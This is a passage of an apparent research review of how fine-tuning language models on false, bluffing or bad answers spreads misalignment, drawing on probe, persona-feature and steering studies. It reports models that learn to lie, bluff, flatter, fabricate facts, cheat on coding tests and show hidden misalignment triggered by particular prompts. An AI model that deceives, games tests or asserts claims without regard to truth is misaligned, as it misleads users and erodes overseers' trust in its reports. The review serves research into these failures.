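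These question sets mostly test for harmful or alarming answers, so they measure honesty only indirectly. The models' activations on 50 neutral questions are more relevant evidence. Fine-tuning had shifted these activations along several directions associated with character traits, most of all toward dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism. The shifts were larger when the training answers were more wrong.

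### What the model still believed

The fine-tuned models' answers to open questions were about as wrong as those in their fine-tuning data, but in multiple-choice questions the models still tended to choose the true answer. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call this disagreement "internal inconsistency" and suspect that it causes the misalignment. On their account, a model that keeps asserting what it still represents as false becomes worse in general.

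The more wrong the training answers were, the less accurately the probe distinguished such answers from true ones after training. By this measure, the model's belief in the truth had partly eroded, though it survived by the other measure. Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models showed a similar partial shift.

A second experiment tested the idea by changing single facts, as a developer might when updating a model's knowledge. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the model already clearly believed. They trained the model to assert a false version of each, for example that Remain won Britain's 2016 referendum on EU membership by 52 to 48 percent.

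They generated the training answers for each false fact in two ways. For the "instructed" version, they told the model writing the answers to answer questions on the topic incorrectly, using the false claim, and never to admit that it was false. For the "immersive" version, they described a world in which the claim was true, along with its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim was true. They removed both kinds of instruction before training, so each version contained only ordinary questions and answers that asserted the same falsehood.

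The probe then gave a measure of how much of the original belief was left:

surviving belief = (mean score of true statements − mean score of false statements) ÷ σ

Here the scores are the probe's ratings of statements about the fact, and σ is the standard deviation of its ratings on unrelated prompts. Suppose σ is 0.5. If true statements about the referendum average 0.9 and false ones average 0.3, surviving belief is 1.2. If training moves those averages to 0.4 and 0.6, surviving belief falls to −0.4, which is negative because the probe now rates the false statements higher than the true ones.

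Among the instructed models, those that kept more of the true belief were more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on the institute's. The model trained on the falsehood about Pluto was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. When the researchers compare the two framings, they give the 0.96 figure with Pluto excluded, so it probably describes eleven facts. That is a high correlation, but with so few points it could easily change.

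This result also fits poorly with the first experiment. Misalignment was greatest here where the probe still separated the trained answers from the truth well, but in the first experiment it was greatest where the probe had become worst at separating them. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because one test covers a whole subject and the other a single fact. But the claim that misalignment comes from surviving belief relies on multiple-choice answers in the first experiment and on the probe in the second.

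### The same falsehood in two framings

On Betley and colleagues' questions, the immersive model was less misaligned than the instructed one for all 12 facts. On the institute's questions, it was less misaligned for 11 and tied on the other, a fact about mitochondria. Most of the immersive models had come to believe the false version. On Betley and colleagues' questions, the difference in misalignment was largest for textbook facts, such as which ocean is the largest, and close to zero for some news items, such as Jon Fosse's Nobel Prize. That is roughly what one would expect if misalignment comes from conflict with an entrenched belief, since models have presumably read about the largest ocean far more often than about Fosse's prize.

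Belief doesn't explain the whole difference, though. Even at the same level of surviving belief, misalignment rose more slowly in the immersive models. The instructed answers came from a model that had just been told to mislead, and their wording may reflect that.

Other work on implanting beliefs helps explain why the immersive story was convincing. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) found that when models are trained on invented documents, it matters much more whether the documents are consistent and state the false fact directly than whether they look realistic. *Negation Neglect* (Mayne, McKinney et al., 2026) found that fine-tuning on documents that flag a claim as false can make a model believe the claim. So whether a human reader would recognize a text as false is a poor guide to what a model will believe after training on it.

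Getting a model to believe a falsehood may also weaken its ability to separate other true statements from false ones. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes small Llama models trained on documents that treated one false claim as true, such as a wrong way to bake cakes. The author then used a probe to rate 40 simple statements, such as that the Great Wall is in China. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the average ratings of true and false statements fell from 0.88 before training to between 0.67 and 0.78 after it. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap unchanged, but training on ordinary mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75, so falsehood can't be the only cause.

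Screening the data for harmful content before training would not have revealed that the instructed versions were worse. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues tried two filters, the safety classifier Llama Guard and a GPT-4o judge. Neither flagged more than about 2 percent of any false-fact dataset, although both flagged at least three quarters of the answers in datasets of bad medical and financial advice. A school quiz with a false statement about a referendum contains nothing harmful for such filters to flag. If the belief account is right, the harm depends on how the text relates to what a particular model already believes, which a filter can't detect from the text alone.

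A simple word-counting classifier could distinguish the two framings 89 percent of the time. But when the researchers trained it on six facts and tested it on a seventh, it was right only 60 percent of the time, close to chance, because it had learned wording specific to each fact. Scoring the datasets along the model's own trait directions worked somewhat better. Both false versions scored higher than their true controls on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, but the two scored about equally, so this method detected falsehood without predicting how much damage it would do. The instructed version did score somewhat higher on sycophancy, dishonesty and manipulativeness for each of the seven facts tested this way. However, only the sycophancy difference was statistically clear for all seven, and that may reflect the instruction to go along with the claim.

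### Wrong guesses about an author

The experiments that seem to disagree asked models to infer an author's gender from a blog post, which they can often do even when they would normally decline to guess. Researchers gave 400 blog posts by authors of known gender to Qwen 2.5 32B and told it to reason from the evidence and commit to an answer. It was wrong 29 percent of the time. Sometimes its reasoning pointed to one gender and its final line named the other.

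The researchers built true and false training sets from these answers in two ways. In the "filter" version, they trained one model on the 284 correct answers and another on the roughly 116 wrong ones, which were the model's own mistakes and included the reasoning that led to them. In the "overwrite" version, they trained both models on the 284 correct answers, but for one model they changed the final word to the opposite gender and left the reasoning alone. The two sets differed by one word per example, which made for a very closely matched control.

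The trained models were then tested on tasks unrelated to blogs, including MASK, questions with false premises, questions that invite common misconceptions, tests of flattery and a set of questions on topics censored in China. On the censorship questions, all four models repeated the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, whether they had trained on true or false answers. Training had changed the models, but the truth of the labels made almost no difference. The result was the same with Gemma 3 27B, with reinforcement learning and with a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

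A model can't learn to lie from an answer that it thinks is right, so the researchers looked for wrong answers that it might know were wrong. They sampled 16 answers per post and had a judge rate how persuasive each one was, ignoring whether it was correct. They kept 34 that were persuasive and wrong. In 74 percent of these cases, a probe identified the true gender of the post's author from the model's activations before the model began to reason.

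Training on these 34 answers produced the only sign of spread. The resulting model was the most dishonest of the four compared on the censorship questions, and the only one that repeated official framing more than the original model did. The effect was weak, and the model did no worse on MASK. The researchers didn't run the rest of their tests on it.

They also tried giving the model a dishonest motive. One prompt described it as an expert profiler, and another as a deceiver who privately knows the author's gender and must argue for the wrong one. The deceiver prompt did not consistently make models more or less dishonest elsewhere, although it should have made them more dishonest if models generalize from the character their training implies.

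### Possible reasons for the different results

The experiments differ in so many ways that they may not conflict at all.

| | Graded wrong answers | Guesses about authors |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Usually well known to the model | Uncertain |
| Source of the errors | Deliberate, then made worse | Real mistakes, or changed labels |
| Wrong examples | About 1,700 per level in mathematics | 34 to 284 |
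| Models | Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-4-31B | Qwen 2.5 32B, Gemma 3 27B |
| Main tests | Harmful or alarming answers | Evasion, lying under pressure, flattery |

The most promising explanation is that misalignment grows with the strength of the belief that the training contradicts. A model is certain that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, but it can only guess who wrote a blog post, so training it to make the opposite guess contradicts very little. This would explain why the authorship data had a small effect. It also fits the results for the 34 persuasive falsehoods, which were the examples most likely to contradict a belief the model held and the only ones that had any effect.

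But the evidence that the model "knew" the truth in those cases is thin. With 34 examples, 74 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 57 to 85 percent, and guessing would give 50. The researchers had also trained the probe on the authors' real genders, so it may have picked up information in the activations that the model never combined into a belief. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured belief partly through the model's multiple-choice answers, which is a stricter test of whether the model can use what it knows.

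In the graded datasets, falsehoods that are harder to believe are also more blatant, so blatancy could be what matters instead of disbelief. An answer that puts the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is both hard to believe and absurd, and a model might learn from the absurdity that it is playing a careless or mocking character. Two results count against this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice. The instructed and immersive datasets also had different effects, even though they asserted the same false facts and so were equally blatant. But Hu and colleagues found that neither subtle nor severe errors consistently had the larger effect, so blatancy may still matter in some subjects.

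The small amount of data is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Thirty-four examples is a tiny training set, and even the largest authorship set was about a sixth the size of a mathematics level. Hu and colleagues did find an effect from about 100 wrong medical answers, but it was clear in only one model. The authorship training was strong enough to change answers about censorship, but it may still have been too weak to spread dishonesty. Training on 34 blatantly wrong trivia answers would be a useful check on both experiments, because it would show whether a set that small has any effect.

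A difference between models is a weaker explanation, because both groups used Qwen and Gemma models of broadly similar sizes. But models in the same family can respond differently. When Domingues and colleagues ran the same training on eight models, Qwen3-32B changed considerably and Qwen3.8-27B hardly at all. The simplest way to settle this would be to run one group's experiment on the other's main model, but neither group did.

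Much of the disagreement may come from differences in what the researchers measured. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues mostly counted harmful answers, while the authorship tests mostly measured dishonesty. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual misalignment questions. In 68 percent of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible change. In most of those pairs, the largest difference was in deception. A model could therefore become hostile without lying more under pressure, or the reverse, so both findings could be true of the same model. The graded experiment doesn't directly show that disbelieved answers make a model less honest.

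### Whether the falsehood has an innocent explanation

The wrong guesses about authors came with reasons, so the training data showed a character who weighs the evidence and makes an honest mistake. But the errors in the graded datasets were deliberate, and a confident statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid has no obvious innocent explanation.

Role-play is the clearest case in which a model has an excuse for saying something false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures such as Darwin, who would have endorsed ideas now known to be false. On a scale where 0 is the probe's average rating for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones, training raised the rating of the figure's mistaken beliefs by only 0.05. When someone challenged such a claim, the model defended it 14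 percent of the time. The model still represented as false the claims it made in character.

In models made misaligned by training on bad medical advice, by contrast, ratings of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the models defended their false claims 56 percent of the time across all the categories tested. Role-play left a wide gap between what the model said and what it represented as true, while the training that produced misalignment narrowed the gap, at least on some subjects. This is a problem for a simple version of the belief account, because if the gap alone caused misalignment, role-play should cause it. Sturgeon and colleagues studied the role-playing models' beliefs rather than their general conduct, so they may have missed some harm, but the result suggests that contradicting a belief matters less when the model has a reason to do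 so.

The changed labels in the authorship experiment had no such reason behind them, since the reasoning supported one gender and the last line gave the other. Even so, they did no more damage than true labels. The model may have learned only to end with the other word, which would have little use outside the task. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* argues more generally that ordinary fine-tuning shapes what a model does rather than what it believes, so training it to lie more often may teach a simple reflex.

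### Misalignment that appears only in familiar contexts

*Conditional misalignment* gives another reason to be careful with negative results. Dubiński and colleagues built a dataset called Obvious Lies, which pairs 6,000 trivia questions with confidently wrong answers, such as that Mars is the 47th planet from the Sun. During training, a prompt described the model as answering trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully. This gave the lies an innocent explanation and mostly prevented misalignment. A GPT-4.1 model trained on lies it had written itself gave no misaligned answers under similar prompts, or under a prompt that described it as answering correctly.

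When the model was given its exact training prompt again, 11.6 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The prompt had told it to answer these questions, on subjects such as wishes and boredom, truthfully and helpfully. The rate was 21.6 percent when the lies in its training data came from another model, Qwen3-32B.

With a longer prompt that described the wrong answers as a kind of game, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 2.1 percent after training on its own lies and 18.4 percent after training on another model's. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 15.1 and 16.1 percent, so the source of the lies made almost no difference. The answers in all these datasets were obviously false, and any of these models would have known it, so whether a model knows the answers are false can't by itself determine how far misalignment spreads. The source of the text can't explain why the two main experiments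 disagree, though, because both mostly trained models on their own writing.

Including reasoning in the training data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate under the training prompt was 3.1 percent after training on another model's lies and the reasoning that led to them. The reasoning typically gave a harmless motive, that the user wanted a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B again showed no benefit, at 17 percent. The authorship data also contained reasoning, which may partly explain why it did so little harm, but the Qwen result makes that a weak argument.

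Similar hidden effects appeared with other data. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 20 percent insecure code normally gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 22.3 percent of the time when the prompt asked for the answer in a code template. When trained on recipes of which 20 percent were for poisonous fish dishes, it generally behaved well, but 8.7 percent of its replies were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Insecure code requested for a security course had seemed safe to train on, but GPT-4.1 trained on it gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when questions came in a classroom-style prompt.

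The authorship researchers deliberately tested their models on tasks very different from those used in training. That is the right way to look for a general trait, but it could miss dishonesty that appears only when a prompt asks the model to reason rigorously and end with a final answer. Repeating the MASK questions in that format would help to rule this out. If the models then lied about politics or medicine, the habit would extend across subjects but appear only with that kind of prompt, and neither set of experiments measured this kind of spread.

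### Claims with no belief behind them

The shopping assistant sometimes claimed that a phone had a feature when its table showed otherwise, and sometimes when the table had no information about the feature. On the belief account, training on claims that contradict the table should do more damage to the model's behavior elsewhere than training on claims the table neither supports nor contradicts. If so, rewarding unsupported claims would be less dangerous than rewarding lies, even though both might mislead customers equally.

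Villegas-Suarez and colleagues can't confirm this from their experiments, because they left out the cases that would test it. They dropped every candidate fact that the original model didn't already believe, because there was no belief to overturn. All of these facts were events after the model's training data ended. Dropping them makes sense for the study's purpose, but asserting something about an event you have never heard of is close to the usual form of truth-indifference. The researchers list such events as untested.

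Other evidence suggests that some dishonesty can spread even when the training doesn't contradict a firm belief the model has about the subject. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, training on hallucinated answers, which typically assert things the model has no information about, changed other behaviors. Wang and colleagues' cheating models became more likely to report results from tools they didn't have. Contradicting a firm belief may still make broad misalignment much more likely.

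One possible explanation is that the model has a belief about its own ignorance in these cases. An assistant given an empty table entry may have no view on whether the microwave has a quick-start button, but still represent that it hasn't been told, and a confident "yes" contradicts that belief. Overconfidence was among the traits that shifted most in the graded experiments, which is consistent with this explanation, but nobody has measured whether models hold such beliefs during this kind of training.

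Researchers could test this idea with the shopping data. They would train one model only on "yes" answers about features that the table lists as missing, and another only on "yes" answers about features that the table doesn't mention. Each model would have a control that answers honestly. Before and after training, the researchers would ask separately whether the product has the feature and whether the table shows that it does. If the second model becomes more likely to invent facts about medicine, and does so most when it can still correctly report that the table didn't mention the feature, then knowing that it doesn't know the answer would be enough for truth-indifference to generalize.

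## Inside the model: personas

According to the persona account, bad behavior spreads because training on narrow bad examples strengthens a character the model could already portray, and the character's other traits come with it. Behavior alone can't confirm this, because a model that had picked up several separate bad habits might give the same answers. Researchers have therefore looked for such characters in models' activations, then tried adding and removing them. Which characters they find matters a good deal for truth-indifference, since a villain and a pushy salesperson would spread different behaviors.

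### How examples favor a character

People's traits tend to go together in the writing that models learn from. A dealer who lies about a car's mileage, for example, will probably lie about its accidents too. Joshi, Rando and colleagues applied this idea to truth in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), before anyone had described emergent misalignment. They proposed that models learn a "truthful persona" from features that reliable authors share, and found that fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unseen topics.

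Marks and colleagues hold that training a model on an answer favors characters who would be likely to give it. Suppose the model gives some weight to three characters who might be running the phone shop. The sincere assistant says "yes, it's waterproof" 98 percent of the time when the phone is waterproof and 2 percent when it isn't. The salesperson says it 80 percent of the time in both cases. The liar says it 10 percent of the time when it's true and 90 percent when it's false. With these invented numbers, two training examples change the weights as follows.

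| Character | Starting weight | After a "yes" about a phone that isn't waterproof | After another "yes", about a phone that is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere assistant | 90% | 18% | 23% |
| Salesperson | 9% | 73% | 76% |
| Liar | 1% | 9% | 1% |

The false "yes" counts heavily against the sincere assistant but fits both the liar and the salesperson. The true "yes" then nearly rules out the liar, who would probably have said no. So rewarding a model for saying yes whatever the table shows should favor the salesperson, while training it only on wrong answers should favor the liar. If that's right, most experiments on wrong answers have been strengthening the liar, although studying truth-indifference requires the salesperson.

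Marks and colleagues think it goes somewhat too far to treat fine-tuning as only an update of this kind. Later training also gives models a few new internal features.

### Finding a trait in the activations

One way to find a trait is to compare a model's activations when it shows the trait with its activations when it shows the opposite. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They described a character with some trait, such as agreeing with people regardless of correctness, and had the model continue the text. They did the same with a character who had the opposite trait. A judge model discarded text that was incoherent or didn't show the intended trait. The researchers then averaged the activations from each set at one layer of the model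 and subtracted:

trait direction = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite

They steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations as it wrote. If steering makes the answers more sycophantic, the direction has some causal influence on sycophancy.

Directions for evil and sycophancy appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining and still worked on the finished chat model. This is good evidence for the first step of the persona account, in which models learn traits from ordinary text and keep them through later training. The directions did change during training, and the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions.

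In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped whole characters in a similar way. They prompted three open models to play 275 roles and computed a direction for each. The roles differed most in how much they resembled the default assistant, which sat near one extreme. Roles such as consultant and reviewer were close to it, while the bard and the trickster were far away. The main dimensions were nearly identical when they ran the same text through a version of Gemma 2 27B that had only been pretrained. The assistant therefore seems to occupy one region of a space of characters that the model had already learned in pretraining.

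### What bad advice changes

Contrasting prompts can find only the traits that someone thinks to ask about. Wang and colleagues instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each activation into a few parts drawn from a long list of learned directions called features. They compared how active each of 2.1 million features was in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, then steered the original model with each of 1,000 features that had become more active. They then studied the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

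The strongest of the ten features was a "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it activates most on speech by morally questionable characters, and in chat data, on prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules. Adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, while subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the other nine features involved sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice. Some models that reason in writing named a character. For example, after RL that rewarded insecure code, a version of o3-mini without safety training referred to a "bad boy" persona.

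Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors. Steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. So the feature that best accounts for malice doesn't account for false answers in general, and a model could presumably become malicious without giving more false answers, or the reverse.

Different training data also produced different mixtures of bad behavior. Models trained on insecure code were less likely to give incorrect answers than models trained on bad advice, and more likely to mention a desire for control. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate two of the sarcasm features, while training on subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement, which responds to text that plays down how much something matters. No model's mixture matched the effect of any single feature, so the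 models probably didn't just switch to one evil character.

Malice and falsehood weren't fully separate, however. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on coding tests than in its control, even though the cheating model scored zero on the usual misalignment test. When they added that feature to the original GPT-4o, the model invented more facts but didn't bluff more on the missing-tool questions. Adding another feature, which responds to conversations where one character deceives another, increased both invented facts and bluffing. So the feature they linked to bluffing looks more like lying than indifference to the truth.

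### How far to trust a feature's name

That reading depends on the label "deception", which is an interpretation. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, often with a language model's help. A feature labeled "sarcasm" might respond to exaggeration, or to statements the surrounding text treats as absurd.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such labels carry any information. The researchers fine-tuned four open models on bad medical, legal and security advice, with sound advice as a control, and found the features that differed most between the two. Most seemed unrelated to misalignment. The researchers used the feature descriptions to hand-pick about 30 candidates per model, for things such as manipulation and sarcasm. In three of the models, they also steered with random features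 from the same pool. At their most effective steering strength, the random features produced coherent misaligned answers at most 0.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen ones.

The labels are informative but not very reliable. Only a fifth of the candidates caused misalignment at all. How much a feature grew during fine-tuning also didn't predict the effect of steering with it, which is a problem for attempts to infer a model's new character from the features that changed most.

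A more general weakness of steering is that it can show a feature is sufficient to cause misalignment when added strongly enough, but fine-tuning might still work mainly in another way. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one "harmful jailbreak persona" feature made 62 percent of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning on bad advice had reached at most 35 percent. Subtracting a feature from a misaligned model is a better test, and the results were mixed. Subtracting some features reduced misalignment to about 1 percent, but in Qwen and Gemma 2, subtracting the feature that was best at causing misalignment did not consistently remove it.

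### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, came closer to testing the natural cause by choosing the directions before any bad training and keeping them out of the model during that training. The model, Qwen2.5-14B, read the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the answer was the same both times, any difference in the model's activations came from the description of the speaker.

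For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, that captured most of this difference. The overlap between different subjects' sets of directions, or subspaces, averaged 0.51 on a scale where 1 means the same subspace and chance would give less than 0.001. The model apparently represents a reckless programmer and a reckless sports coach in partly the same way.

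Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on narrow bad advice and intervened in several ways.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | – |
| Remove the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Add the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment with a random direction |
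| Remove the subspace from the gradient during fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |
| Remove the subspace from the activations after fine-tuning | 36% fewer than without removal | No reduction with a random subspace |

The effect of adding the subspace increased with strength, from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent. Together with the result of removing it during training, this is the strongest causal evidence so far for the persona account.

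Removing the subspace from the gradient kept the weights from changing directly along those directions but made no difference to misalignment. Nadaf interprets this to mean that the model draws on the persona in its activations when it answers all sorts of questions, while training activates the persona through weight changes in other directions. The comparison with the activation experiment isn't exact, because the gradient runs trained fewer parts of the model.

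The drop to zero could also mean that the model never learned the narrow behavior. With the subspace removed, it stopped giving bad advice on the training subject too, and its score there fell from 0.902 to 0. If it never learned the behavior, the experiment can't show whether the behavior would have spread. Nadaf acknowledges this and adds that the experiment can't distinguish removing a misaligned persona from removing the ability to portray a bad character. A more useful intervention would stop the shopping assistant from misleading patients but leave it overselling phones, and none of Nadaf's interventions had that kind of selective effect.

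The result also comes from a single model, and the effect depends on the method. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller model away from a persona direction during training, instead of removing the direction, misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent. They suggest that training compensated for the constant push.

The choice of a reckless speaker is still interesting because someone reckless doesn't care about the consequences, which is somewhat closer to not caring what is true than wanting to do harm is. But Nadaf counted harmful answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding the subspace would make a model's factual claims depend less on its beliefs.

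### Whether the traits come as a set

If fine-tuning selects a character, the character should behave consistently. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe emergent misalignment as a push toward a broadly coherent "evil" persona. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* found that the persona's coherence depends on the training data. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data, then showed it descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled. After training on bad financial, medical or sports advice, the model chose the misaligned one at least 96 percent of the time. After training on insecure code or on bad security or legal advice, it chose the aligned one every time, even though it also gave harmful answers.

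The models rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than before, which a determined liar would avoid. This weakens a possible defense of the persona account, that a dishonest character would claim to be good. A preliminary analysis of the activations found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful behavior and self-assessment. The two traits may be separate, so that training can change one and leave the other largely unchanged.

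*Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a model can learn one conditional habit from a fictional character while the rest of its behavior hardly changes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful person responds to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. Afterwards, the model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of ordinary conversations in which the user became rude, and in none where the user stayed polite.

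In other stories, helpful and dismissive characters had different harmless quirks, such as talking about bees or about crows when told not to do something. The assistant more often adopted the quirk of the helpful character, whom it resembled. The researchers say that such influence from purely human characters may conflict with the persona selection model. It also complicates the prediction for truth-indifference, because a trait may spread easily between similar characters without all the traits that usually accompany it. An assistant could therefore learn to bluff under some condition and stay conscientious otherwise.

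### Why it is so easy to reverse

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 percent. The same amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 percent.

The disposition disappeared after 120 examples, but that speed alone can't show whether the model's character had changed or it had picked up a superficial habit. A superficial habit could disappear that quickly, but the persona account also predicts quick reversal, because the model can already portray both characters and only has to switch back. Training on correct health advice repaired damage done by training on insecure code, which is more informative because it suggests that something common to both subjects had changed.

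Good behavior on the usual test also doesn't prove that the change is gone. In Wang and colleagues' broader tests, some bad behaviors hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 training steps. Nadaf tried to edit the persona subspace out of a misaligned model's weights after training, but adding the direction back restored the misalignment at the same strength as before the edit.

### Looking for a bluffer

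Most of this work studies evil characters, but *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also includes two that are more relevant. The researchers had GPT-5 answer 6,000 questions in each of three fields (health, careers and car maintenance) as an evil, a sycophantic or a "hallucinating" assistant. For the last, they instructed GPT-5 to fabricate confidently and show "a disregard for truth and verifiable data". They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on the answers, one character and one field at a time.

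All three characters carried over to the other fields, where the sycophantic and hallucinating ones scored substantially higher than the evil one. For example, a model that learned to make things up about health also made things up about cars. The hallucinating models also became easier to misuse. When a harmful request came in a prompt that suited the character, Llama gave usable instructions 72 percent of the time and Qwen 81 percent, while the original models never did.

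Su and colleagues interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning shapes a character, a general disposition that controls behavior across tasks. They also found that wrong advice without a distinct character produced almost no misalignment in these models, unlike in GPT-4o. But the training answers came from a model acting out the trait as strongly as it could, so it isn't surprising that the trait was easy to learn. Rewarding a model for satisfying customers would give a much weaker signal. The misuse test compared the hallucinating models only with the original models, not with models fine-tuned on sound answers, so some of the increase may come from fine-tuning itself. Su and colleagues point out that the evidence from trait directions, which mostly concerns the evil character, is correlational.

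The hallucinating assistant was also instructed to give entirely made-up facts and false information, so its answers would be reliably false, while a bluffer's would sometimes be true. It therefore isn't quite a bluffer either, and in the suspects table it would look more like the liar than the salesperson.

The sycophant is a better match by definition. Moskvoretskii and colleagues define the trait as agreeing regardless of correctness, and *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines it partly as telling users what they want to hear. Sycophancy also seems to depend partly on character. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), models playing more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 cases, although playing any character made most models less sycophantic than usual. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with directions for critical roles, such as a skeptic or a judge.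 The best of these reduced sycophancy 68 percent as much as a direction built for that purpose in Gemma, and 98 percent as much in Qwen. Nobody had designed the roles to control sycophancy, so this result supports the idea that sycophancy varies with a wider character.

None of these studies establishes that the sycophantic persona's claims are independent of its beliefs. A judge model's ratings of how flattering an answer sounds don't measure that. Researchers could look for a salesperson persona in the activations by extracting a direction from the shop setting, contrasting a seller who says yes whatever the table shows with one who answers from the table. If the direction captures indifference, steering with it should increase "yes" answers about missing features without changing "yes" answers that are true. Answers to the medical questions would then show whether the salesperson's disregard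 for the table extends to what the model has learned about drugs.

There might be no such character. Marks and colleagues describe a possibility they call the router view, in which training teaches a model a simple rule for choosing between characters. A model rewarded for keeping users engaged could learn to switch to whichever character is most engaging, even if none of them has that aim. In the shop, it could switch to a sincere but badly informed seller whenever "yes" would please the customer, much as the model in the Olympics example switches from Alice to Bob. Only the choice between characters would ignore the truth. The phrase "bullshit without bullshitter", from *The Polite Liar*, fits this case. Researchers looking for a dishonest character in such a model would not find one, and the model's indifference would be visible only in how its choice of character varied with what the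 customer wanted to hear.

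## Inside the model: one representation of truth or several

Suppose the shopping assistant has one internal signal for whether a statement is true, and everything it tells people depends on that signal. Training it to oversell phones could weaken the connection between the signal and its speech, and its medical answers would then suffer too. If it has one signal for product features and another for drug interactions, the same training might break one connection and leave the other intact. Research on how models represent truth can help decide between these possibilities, but discussions of it often run together three separate claims:

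- The model represents whether a statement is true.
- It uses the same representation in every domain.
- What it says depends on that representation.

A model could represent truth accurately, whether in one place for all subjects or separately for each, without this affecting its answers.

### Representing the truth without using it

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, trained models on a simple game in which a prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival then asks for it. The reward favors telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu fitted a probe to the model's activations in conversations with allies, then tested whether it could recover the value in conversations with rivals. The score is an AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random case of one kind (such as a true statement) above a random case of the other. A score of 1 is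 perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards.

A probe fitted to conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to every rival. In conversations with allies, the secret value and the rewarded answer were always the same, so the probe could have learned to detect either one. When Jayabahu fitted a probe to conversations with both allies and rivals, it identified the value perfectly from the same activations, which suggests that training had not corrupted the model's representation of the truth.

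Two other models learned something closer to truth-indifference. They always told allies the truth but gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was. A probe could still read the value perfectly in both models, so they represented the truth even when their answers didn't depend on it. But the value was in the prompt, like the shop's feature table, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. The indifference stayed limited to rivals, but the training explicitly rewarded honesty toward allies, whereas nothing in the shop training rewards honesty toward patients.

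The game suggests another explanation for why the internal states of Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing models seemed to move toward the answers they were bluffing. The probe came from before RL, when the model's verdicts were mostly right, so it may have tracked both the truth and the verdict the model was about to give.

Fine-tuning can also leave traces that look like a representation of honesty. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two copies of each of five models with up to 9 billion parameters, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two copies' activations almost perfectly. But probes could also distinguish two copies trained on random data unrelated to honesty, with AUROCs of about 0.99 or more. The direction that separated the honest copies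 from the dishonest ones barely worked on reworded questions, where it scored between 0.52 and 0.59. Zolfaghari says these results don't show whether the models trained on wrong answers still represented the right ones.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

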